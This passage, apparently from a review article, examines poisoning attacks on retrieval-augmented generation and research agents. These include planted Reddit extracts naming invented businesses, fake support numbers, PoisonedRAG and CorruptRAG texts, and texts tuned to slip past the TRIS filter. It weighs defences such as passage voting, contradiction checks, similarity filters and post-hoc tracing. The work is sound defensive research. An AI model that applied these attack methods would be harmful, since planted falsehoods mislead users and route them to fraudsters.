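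Altering three pages, or every matching thread in one community, raised the share of runs in which the agents received the text to between 66% and 90%. Agents that received the text named an invented roadside-assistance company in 67% to 100% of reports, but an invented cryptocurrency in at most 30%. In the team's later simulation, with 460 questions about poorly tested health supplements, one altered page made the agent recommend a non-existent compound in 10% of cases.

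All of these reports came from GPT-4o mini, an old and small model, and the planted words were unusually prominent in the extracts. When the agents read whole Reddit threads, where the planted text came at the end and made up at most 4% of the words, they still named the invented entity in 30% to 53% of the runs that included that text.

The researchers could not run the attack on commercial agents, so they looked only at which sources those agents cite. On the same 176 questions, 12.1% of Gemini Deep Research's citations pointed to pages written by users, compared with 0.4% (3 of 748) for OpenAI Deep Research. OpenAI's agent may be much less exposed to this attack, though it could be reading such pages without citing them.

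### Whether further searching corrects the error

An agent that searches several times could find a true page that contradicts a false one. Zou and colleagues' attack succeeded less often against an agent, which seems to support this, but the wording of the agent's own searches may explain part of the drop. SafeSearch found that false pages could still mislead a search agent most of the time.

More searching also gives an agent more chances to retrieve the planted text. In the Cornell study, STORM retrieved the most pages, 28 per question compared with 12.5 for Co-STORM and 6 for OmniThink, and it also retrieved the planted text most often. Its searches kept returning the same threads, so they were not independent. OmniThink was the most resistant once it had retrieved the text, but the researchers attribute this to how it selects passages by similarity to the question.

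Further searches can correct an error only if the web contains something that contradicts it and the agent looks for it. No page states that an invented restaurant doesn't exist. In one of the Cornell examples, Co-STORM recommended a fictional Mexican restaurant near Austin called Sol Azteca, based on a single altered Reddit extract. A search for its address or menu would have found nothing, and a careful person would have taken that as a warning. The agents had no step that checked each recommendation this way.

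In the earlier test of 13 models with web search, three planted pages that seemed to agree worked more often than one. An agent that keeps looking until it finds a second source may accept another of the attacker's pages as confirmation.

A tester can measure the effect of further searching by intercepting the results, as the Cornell team did. The tester plants one false page at the top of the first set of results, leaves the later sets genuine, and allows the agent one, three or ten searches. The agent writes down a provisional answer after each search. The tester then counts how often a false early answer becomes a true final one, and how often a true early answer becomes false. Moving the false page to the third set shows whether an agent that already has the right answer gives it up. Half of the questions should concern real things and half invented ones, since only real things have true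 pages that could contradict the false one.

### Actual misuse

BGR's *You Can Easily Trick AI Chatbots Like ChatGPT And Gemini* summarises press reports that scammers have planted false contact details for companies and that Google's AI has repeated them to people looking for help. Anyone who calls a planted number reaches a fraudster. A company can test for this without publishing anything by regularly asking the main assistants for its support number and checking each answer against the real one.

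Most of the documented activity is commercial promotion, which its sellers call generative engine optimisation. Germain found that AI answers described a brand of cannabis gummies as free from side effects, which Gizmodo notes is untrue. Answers about hair-transplant clinics in Turkey and companies selling gold for retirement accounts were taken from the companies' own press releases. Liu and colleagues found 13 firms advertising such services, at prices from $280 a year to $2,500 a month. *GEOHunter* (2026) mapped a network of 3,755 accounts on three Chinese platforms that place content for assistants to cite. These findings don't measure how much of the promoted material is false, and publishing an accurate page in the hope of a citation is only advertising.

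After the Cornell study drew press coverage, moderators of a Reddit community about medical supplements recognised that somebody was targeting their pages and tightened their rules. This is good evidence that somebody tried to manipulate the pages, but not that it worked.

The most disputed political case is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Russian claims in many languages. In March 2025, the news-rating company NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on false claims from the network and found that the chatbots repeated them in about a third of their answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025, *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*) tested four chatbots and found that only about 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to the network's sites, often with a warning.

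The two results conflict less than they appear to. NewsGuard chose claims that the network was known to spread, and some of its prompts were worded as if the falsehood were true or came from a user who wanted help spreading it, so its figure describes difficult cases rather than ordinary use. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that chatbots cite these sites mainly when better sources are missing, and that their results give little support to the idea that the network has manipulated the models. Neither study measured how often real users see the false claims, which would require the chatbot companies' records.

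### What the companies do

Google and OpenAI told Germain that they knew about the problem and were working on it. A Google spokesperson said that the company's AI Overviews were "99% spam-free", according to BGR. Readers can't check that figure without a definition of spam and a list of the searches behind it. Even if it is accurate, manipulated answers could still cause harm, because the average includes many searches that nobody is trying to manipulate.

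Search Engine Journal reports that Google clarified on May 15, 2026 that its spam policies cover attempts to manipulate the AI-generated answers in its search. This gives Google a stated reason to penalise pages that previously fell into a grey area. Its guide for site owners adds that seeking inauthentic mentions "isn't as helpful as it might seem". The Fudan tests ended before the clarification, so they can't show whether it has made any difference. Repeating the tests now would give a comparison, although Google's models and index have also changed.

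Other companies also don't have to follow Google's penalties. If the LinkedIn account is right, ChatGPT kept citing pages that Google had already removed. Several Chinese companies, by contrast, own both the assistant and some of the sites it draws on. Wenxin took 24.4% of its citations from sites belonging to its owner, Baidu, and Doubao took 25.9% from ByteDance's. Unlike an outside tester, a company that runs both can see which accounts are new, which have suddenly changed subject, and which publish the same text in many places.

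Liu and colleagues sent their findings to all ten companies. Six, the makers of Doubao, Qwen, Kimi, ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google AI, acknowledged the findings and indicated that they would take them into account in future work on their products.

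## Testing the defences

An operator can try to stop a planted document when someone adds it to the corpus, while it is stored there, during retrieval, when the model compares the retrieved texts, or after a user reports a wrong answer. Every defence assumes something about planted texts, such as that they read oddly or that true texts outnumber them, and fails when the assumption is wrong.

Testing a defence takes four runs, with and without the defence on both clean and planted documents. Many published tests leave out the run on clean documents with the defence switched on. That run matters because a system that discarded every retrieved text would have an attack success rate (ASR) close to zero but would gain nothing from retrieval.

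Suppose a defence lowers clean accuracy from 80% to 76% but raises accuracy under attack from 30% to 70%. If $p$ is the share of questions that somebody attacks, the defence saves more right answers than it loses only when

$$0.40\,p > 0.04\,(1-p)$$

which means that $p$ must exceed about 9%. Most systems probably face far fewer attacks than that. The defence might still be worth having, since a false answer that somebody chose on purpose can do more harm than an ordinary mistake, but an operator can't make that choice without knowing the clean accuracy.

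### Control over who can add texts

Operators can restrict who may add files, hold new files until somebody approves them, and record each text's author, source and date. These controls work equally well against clumsy and well-written falsehoods because they don't depend on the wording. They are meant to stop outsiders, so a trusted employee can get past them, as can a false edit on a site the operator has approved, such as Wikipedia.

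Of the 56 defence papers in the survey by Xu and colleagues, only four describe defences that act mainly on the corpus. Two of those trace planted texts after an attack. The other two are D-RAG, which manages provenance and access without a central authority, and Proof-Carrying Answers, which uses cryptography to prove which sources an answer's evidence came from but cannot prove that the evidence is true.

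The standard attack success rate can't measure these controls, because it assumes that the planted document is already in the corpus. A tester can instead try to add harmless marked files by every available route, using the accounts of an outsider, a new employee and an administrator. The tester then records how many files reach the index and how long each stays there before somebody notices.

A defence that delays or filters new texts also delays or excludes true ones. In the Wikipedia data from Carlini and colleagues, 90% of reverts came within a day, so a system that waited a day before indexing an edit would avoid most of the vandalism that volunteers catch, but it would also be a day behind on the news. Tests without planted documents should therefore include questions about recent events.

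### Filters on the corpus

A filter can screen out suspicious texts before anyone asks a question. Zou and colleagues tested two such filters. One removed exact duplicates, which had no effect because no two planted texts were identical.

The other filter used perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a text's wording improbable. It relies on planted texts reading oddly, as the near-nonsense passages of Zhong and colleagues do. But a black-box PoisonedRAG text is an ordinary question followed by fluent prose from GPT-4. Any threshold that caught most of the planted texts also flagged a large share of the genuine ones. The white-box texts were slightly easier to detect because tuning had made their wording a little less natural. The test would be hard to repeat exactly, because the only "model" the researchers name for calculating perplexity is a tokeniser, which splits text into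 tokens and assigns no probabilities.

Even a much better filter would flag mostly genuine texts in a corpus of this size. The Natural Questions collection has 2,681,468 texts, and 500 were planted for the test. A filter that caught all 500 and wrongly flagged only 1% of the genuine texts would flag about 26,800 of them, so fewer than 2% of the flagged texts would be planted. If the system checked only the five retrieved texts, the same filter would remove a genuine text for about one clean question in 20. This smaller loss may explain why most filters work after retrieval. Filters that look for commands are no substitute, because they let nearly all false statements through.

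### Rewording the question and grading the texts

The planted texts in most tests contain the exact question, so one possible defence is to have a model reword the question before searching. Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 write five rewordings of each question and searched with each one. The table gives the black-box results. The retrieval score is again the average share of planted texts among the top five.

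| Dataset | Retrieval score before | After | ASR before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.96 | 0.83 | 97% | 87% |
| HotpotQA | 1.00 | 1.00 | 99% | 93% |
| MS-MARCO | 0.89 | 0.70 | 91% | 79% |

The white-box rates fell by 4 to 9 points. Rewording the question helps little because a dense retriever places the two versions close together.

*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* repeated the question-rewording test with one planted text per question and GPT-4o mini. The attack success rate of a plain PoisonedRAG text fell from 69% to 65% on Natural Questions and from 69% to 54% on MS-MARCO, and stayed about the same on HotpotQA. The success rate of CorruptRAG, whose planted text calls the true answer outdated, fell from 97% to 91% on Natural Questions and from 92% to 74% on MS-MARCO. Much of the MS-MARCO drop came from retrieval. The retriever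 returned CorruptRAG's fixed-wording text for 95% of the original questions but only 82% of the reworded ones. When it did return the text for a reworded question, the model still gave its false answer about 90% of the time.

Both tests report only retrieval scores and the attack success rate (ASR), so the defence's effect on clean accuracy is unknown. Rewording a question could change its meaning slightly and retrieve the wrong genuine texts. The defence also adds a model call for every question.

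Zou and colleagues also attacked two systems that check their own work. Self-RAG uses a model trained to decide when to retrieve and to criticise its own drafts, while CRAG grades the retrieved texts. Across three datasets and both versions of the attack, 70% to 87% of the attacks still succeeded, compared with 90% to 99% on the basic system. The checks test whether a text is relevant, and planted texts are relevant. Self-RAG also uses its own trained model, which may explain some of its lower rate.

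### Adding correct passages

An operator can also add true texts instead of removing false ones. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* tested this defence, as described earlier, by having GPT-4o mini write five correct passages for each target question and having the retriever return ten texts instead of five. The table gives the results for all three datasets.

| Dataset | PoisonedRAG before | After | CorruptRAG before | After |
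|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 69% | 14% | 97% | 80% |
| HotpotQA | 83% | 1% | 98% | 74% |
| MS-MARCO | 69% | 17% | 92% | 72% |

The CorruptRAG columns show results for the fixed wording, and the version in natural prose did about as well. The paper's discussion gives 1% for PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions, but that matches the HotpotQA row, so the figure is probably from the wrong dataset.

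These results are close to a best case for the operator, because the defence requires knowing which questions an attacker will choose and what the right answers are. An operator who knew both for every question would not need retrieval. Part of the fall in attack success may also come from doubling the number of retrieved texts, which weakens a plain false claim even if the operator adds nothing. The method is still practical for a short list of the most important answers, such as a company's support number or the name of its chief executive, though these would remain vulnerable to a text that explains away the true answer.

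### Answering from each passage alone

In ordinary RAG, the model reads all the passages together, so one false passage can affect how it interprets the others. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, remove that possibility with a method called RobustRAG:

1. The system divides the retrieved passages into groups of one or more.
2. The model answers the question separately from each group, without seeing the others.
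3. The system combines the separate answers into one.

A planted passage can then corrupt only the answer from its own group. Combining the answers is the difficult step, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. Xiang and colleagues offer two solutions.

In keyword aggregation, the system extracts the keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one. The model then writes the final answer from the question and the most frequent keywords, without the passages.

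Decoding aggregation produces a single answer token by token. At each step, the model predicts the next token separately for each group, and the system adds up each token's probabilities across the groups. Every probability lies between 0 and 1, so a corrupted group can shift the total for any token by at most 1.

A simplified vote shows why limiting each passage's influence makes a guarantee possible. Suppose the system retrieves ten passages and the model answers from each one alone. It answers correctly from seven and abstains on the other three, which don't address the question. An attacker then replaces some of the seven with passages that all support the same false answer.

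| Passages replaced | Right votes | False votes | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 0 | Right answer |
| 1 | 6 | 1 | Right answer |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | Right answer |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | Right answer |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | False answer |

Each replacement costs the right answer one vote and gives the false answer one, so the right answer wins as long as

$$r - k' > k', \quad \text{or} \quad k' < \frac{r}{2}$$

where $r$ is the number of right votes and $k'$ the number of planted passages. This holds whatever the planted passages contain, because even the most persuasive one has a single vote. It is also the worst case. If the planted passages pushed out the three abstaining ones first, the right answer would survive four planted passages and tie at five.

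If two of the five retrieved passages give the right answer and an attacker replaces one of them with a false passage, the vote is tied at one each and the system can't guarantee a correct answer. Many questions are in this position because few of the top five passages usually contain the answer. Xiang and colleagues note that, in general, useful true passages have to outnumber the false ones, or even a person reading them could not tell which answer is right.

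The researchers express the guarantee with a quality score $M$, which for short questions is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise:

$$M(r', a) \ge \tau \quad \text{for every } r' \in \mathcal{R}'$$

Here $a$ is the reference answer, and $\mathcal{R}'$ contains every response the system could give when an attacker who knows everything about it plants $k'$ passages with any content, at any rank. If $\tau$ is 1 for a question, the system will answer it correctly whatever those passages contain. There are infinitely many possible texts, but each passage has limited influence, so an algorithm can compute the worst possible keyword count or sum of probabilities instead of trying every text. The certified accuracy is the share of questions with this guarantee.

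The main tests allowed one planted passage among ten. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, RobustRAG had a clean accuracy of 71% and a certified accuracy of 38%. Ordinary RAG had a clean accuracy of 69% and no certified accuracy. For the other questions that RobustRAG got right, the method can't determine whether an attack would work. Against actual PoisonedRAG texts and embedded instructions, the attack success rate fell from over 90% to about 10%.

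Xu and colleagues report that certified accuracy on RealtimeQA was much higher, at 69% to 71%, when the questions were multiple-choice. Votes are easy to count when every answer is one of a few letters, so much of the loss on open questions probably comes from comparing free text. An operator whose questions have a fixed set of answers may therefore get a much stronger guarantee.

Clean accuracy on RealtimeQA did not suffer, but other tests were less favourable. A model that reads passages separately can't combine a film's director from one passage with the director's birthplace from another. Munir and colleagues tested RobustRAG with planted texts on HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts. Its accuracy was 5% on 100 questions and 53% in a repeat with 30, using the same rule for combining answers. A different setting raised it to 67%. They could not explain the gap between the first two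 figures, and their version extracted keywords by a simpler method than the original. RobustRAG also needed 31 to 36 model calls per question in their tests.

The guarantee covers a stated number of planted passages, so its usefulness depends on how well the operator can estimate how many an attacker will plant. In the ten-passage example, it would not cover the five texts that PoisonedRAG plants by default.

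### Looking for contradictions

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also has the model answer from each passage alone, but uses the answers to select passages instead of counting them as votes. A second model, trained to recognise contradictions, compares every pair of answers. The system then looks for the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict each other and passes that set to the main model. If two sets are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked passages.

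Suppose the question is again who heads OpenAI. The passages ranked first and third name Sam Altman, the second and fourth are planted and name Tim Cook, and the fifth is unrelated and contradicts neither side. The two largest sets of passages that don't contradict each other have three passages each. The system picks the set that contains the top-ranked passage, so the model receives the Altman passages and the unrelated one. If a planted passage had ranked first, the system would have picked the Cook set.

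Shen and colleagues justify favouring high-ranked documents by arguing that high ranks are harder to corrupt. They have web search in mind, where search engines have fought ranking manipulation for more than 20 years. The assumption fails when a dense retriever is used and the planted text is written for the question, because such texts tend to rank at the top. For this reason, Xiang and colleagues do not use rank as evidence. Favouring high ranks is reasonable for a system built on a major search engine but risky for one that searches a company's files.

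If at most a fifth of the passages are planted and the contradiction model makes few enough errors, the chance that the method's chosen set contains a planted passage is proven to shrink rapidly as the number of passages grows. With a perfect contradiction model, the set contains exactly the genuine passages whenever fewer than half are planted.

The theorem's conditions are hard to meet with the small numbers of passages that most systems use. With ten passages, two of them planted, the model must wrongly find a contradiction between two genuine answers less than 6.25% of the time. The model that Shen and colleagues use is wrong on about 9% of a standard test and 30% of a deliberately difficult one. Those errors include other kinds of mistake, so the model may still meet the condition, but with little margin. The theorem also holds only when the number of passages is "large enough", a threshold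 it doesn't specify.

A bigger problem is that the theorem assumes every genuine passage contradicts the planted ones, but irrelevant passages don't contradict anything. For example, one of five passages might give the true answer, while two are planted and two are irrelevant. The planted passages are then a minority of the five but a majority of those that give an answer, so the largest consistent set includes them. Like voting, the method needs true passages to outnumber false ones.

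Shen and colleagues report that their defence resists attacks better than earlier ones, has high accuracy when no false documents are planted, and gives better results on long answers. For ten passages, the system generates ten separate answers, compares them in 45 pairs, and then generates a final answer. With up to about 20 passages, it can quickly check every possible set. With more, it samples smaller sets at random, favouring reliable passages.

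### Removing texts that look alike

Planted texts for the same question often resemble one another, because the same model wrote them from the same instructions. *TrustRAG* therefore sorts the retrieved texts into two groups by their vectors and removes a group whose members are suspiciously close together. A single planted text forms no such group, and the method could remove genuine texts instead. To avoid this, it also measures how many words the texts in a group share. The remaining texts go to a second stage, which compares them with the model's own knowledge.

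Genuine texts about the same event also resemble one another. *CamoDocs* tested TrustRAG with no attack on NeoQA, a set of questions about fictional events that a model can't have learned in training. TrustRAG removed 91% of the retrieved documents, and the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 29% to 6%. Changing the similarity threshold did not solve the problem. The researchers were presenting an attack and had reason to choose a difficult case, but systems that answer from private files face much the same case every day.

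This result also casts doubt on tests that use only well-known facts. If a model already knows the answers, a filter that removes nearly every document will lower the attack success rate (ASR) and leave accuracy almost unchanged. Testers should therefore include questions that the model can't answer without documents.

Munir and colleagues built a defence called TRIS from three filters. A grouping filter converts the retrieved texts into vectors with a different encoder, sorts them into three groups and keeps the largest. An opening filter removes any text whose first 20 tokens closely match the question. A knowledge filter has a model answer the question without documents and removes texts that strongly contradict its answer. It keeps any text it can't assess. The table compares the first two filters with other defences, using GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 retrieved texts and five planted texts per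 question.

| Defence | Natural Questions: ASR | Accuracy | HotpotQA: ASR | Accuracy | MS-MARCO: ASR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 33% | 87% | 13% | 64% | 32% |
| TrustRAG | 2% | 74% | 11% | 57% | 20% | 60% |
| RobustRAG | 2% | 63% | 1% | 5% | 5% | 76% |
| TRIS | 3% | 74% | 14% | 58% | 4% | 76% |

Munir and colleagues measured what they call "clean accuracy" with the planted texts present, so their table shows how much accuracy each defence recovers under attack, but not how much it loses when there is no attack. Without any attack or defence, accuracy was 76%, 74% and 82% on the three datasets. TrustRAG ran without its comparison with the model's knowledge, and RobustRAG did better with other settings, so the researchers claim only that TRIS is competitive.

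The opening filter accounted for nearly all of the reduction in ASR. Alone, it cut the ASR on Natural Questions from 67% to 4%, while the grouping filter alone left it at 33% and the knowledge filter alone had no effect. PoisonedRAG's texts open with the question, so the low ASR mainly shows that the filter detects this format, which an ordinary hoax lacks. The two filters that held the standard attack to 3% on Natural Questions let 32% of attacks succeed when the attacker had designed the texts with TRIS in mind.

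Adding the knowledge filter cut that 32% to 15% and raised accuracy from 43% to 61%, but took 16 to 19 seconds longer per question. In the standard test, adding it raised the ASR from 3% to 9%, apparently because it sometimes removed genuine texts that contradicted the model. On ten questions about events after the model's training ended, the filter could not judge any of the texts and kept them all, so it gave no protection on the kind of question where models are easiest to mislead.

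The number of retrieved texts matters too. The ASR under TRIS was 85% to 93% when the system retrieved only five texts, but 3% to 4% when it retrieved ten or more. Munir and colleagues attribute the high rate to the grouping step, which is unreliable with so few texts. Five planted texts can also fill all five places, leaving no true text for any filter to keep. A result measured with 50 texts may therefore not hold for a system that passes five to the model.

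### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

If a false answer gets through, the operator can try to find and delete the texts that caused it. Zou and colleagues consider it impractical to check by hand, because models also make mistakes for many other reasons. Two automatic methods begin when a user reports a wrong answer.

*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes RAGForensics, which retrieves the texts for a question that a user reported and has a language model identify those responsible for the wrong answer. It removes these texts and retrieves again until no planted text remains among the top results. Repetition is necessary because an attacker may have planted more texts than the system retrieves at once, so others would replace the ones removed.

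*Who Taught the Lie?* (2025) presents RAGOrigin, which also starts from a report of a question and the wrong answer a system gave, such as that Tim Cook is the head of OpenAI. It scores how responsible each text is for that answer, using evidence from both the retrieval step and the response.

Both methods assume that somebody notices the error and reports it correctly. By then, other users may already have believed the answer. An attacker could also report a true answer as false to make the tracer delete the genuine texts behind it, so a person should probably approve each deletion. Deleting a text from the index won't help for long if the system copies it again from the same web page.

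*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* presents TRACE, which runs before the model answers and needs no report. It measures how strongly each token in a retrieved text pushes the model towards beginning a confident answer:

$$\text{Influence}(x_i) = \left\lVert \nabla_{x_i} \log P(y \mid x_{1:n}) \right\rVert_2$$

Here $x_i$ is the vector for the $i$-th token, $x_{1:n}$ is the whole text, and $y$ is a fixed phrase, "Yes, the answer is:". The formula measures how much the probability of that phrase changes when the token's vector changes slightly. If the same influential words appear in several texts, TRACE repeats the measurement with those words in place of the fixed phrase, and raises an alarm if influential words again recur across the texts. These words are often the target answer. The method found at least part of that answer for about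 90% of the attacked questions on Natural Questions and MS-MARCO, and for over 70% on HotpotQA.

The settings trade missed attacks against false alarms. A balanced setting, averaged over three small open models, detected 88% of attacks and raised a false alarm on 13% of clean questions. If one question in 1,000 is under attack, that means about 149 false alarms for each attack detected:

$$\frac{0.1316 \times 999}{0.8813 \times 1} \approx 149$$

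A false alarm rate that high can justify a slower check of a question, but not a refusal to answer it. The rate rose to 39% on 17 questions for which at least three genuine passages supported the right answer. TRACE detects agreement on an answer, not whether the answer is true, so it is most likely to flag the questions that a corpus covers best.

With a setting that favours detection, TRACE caught 95% to 100% of attacks, while RAGForensics caught 85% to 99% using the same small models. TRACE took 1 to 9 seconds per question, and RAGForensics took 5 to 17. RAGForensics relies on a language model's judgement, so it might have done better with a larger model. All these tests used five planted texts per question. TRACE's settings require the same words to be influential in at least three texts, so a single planted document would probably go undetected. TRACE also needs access to the model's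 inner parameters, so it can't be used directly on a model that the operator can reach only through a company's service.

A tester can measure a tracing method by labelling the planted texts in advance, reporting the false answer to the method, and counting how many planted and genuine texts it removes. Asking the question again then shows whether the model answers correctly. The model will still fail if it relied on true passages that the method also deleted.
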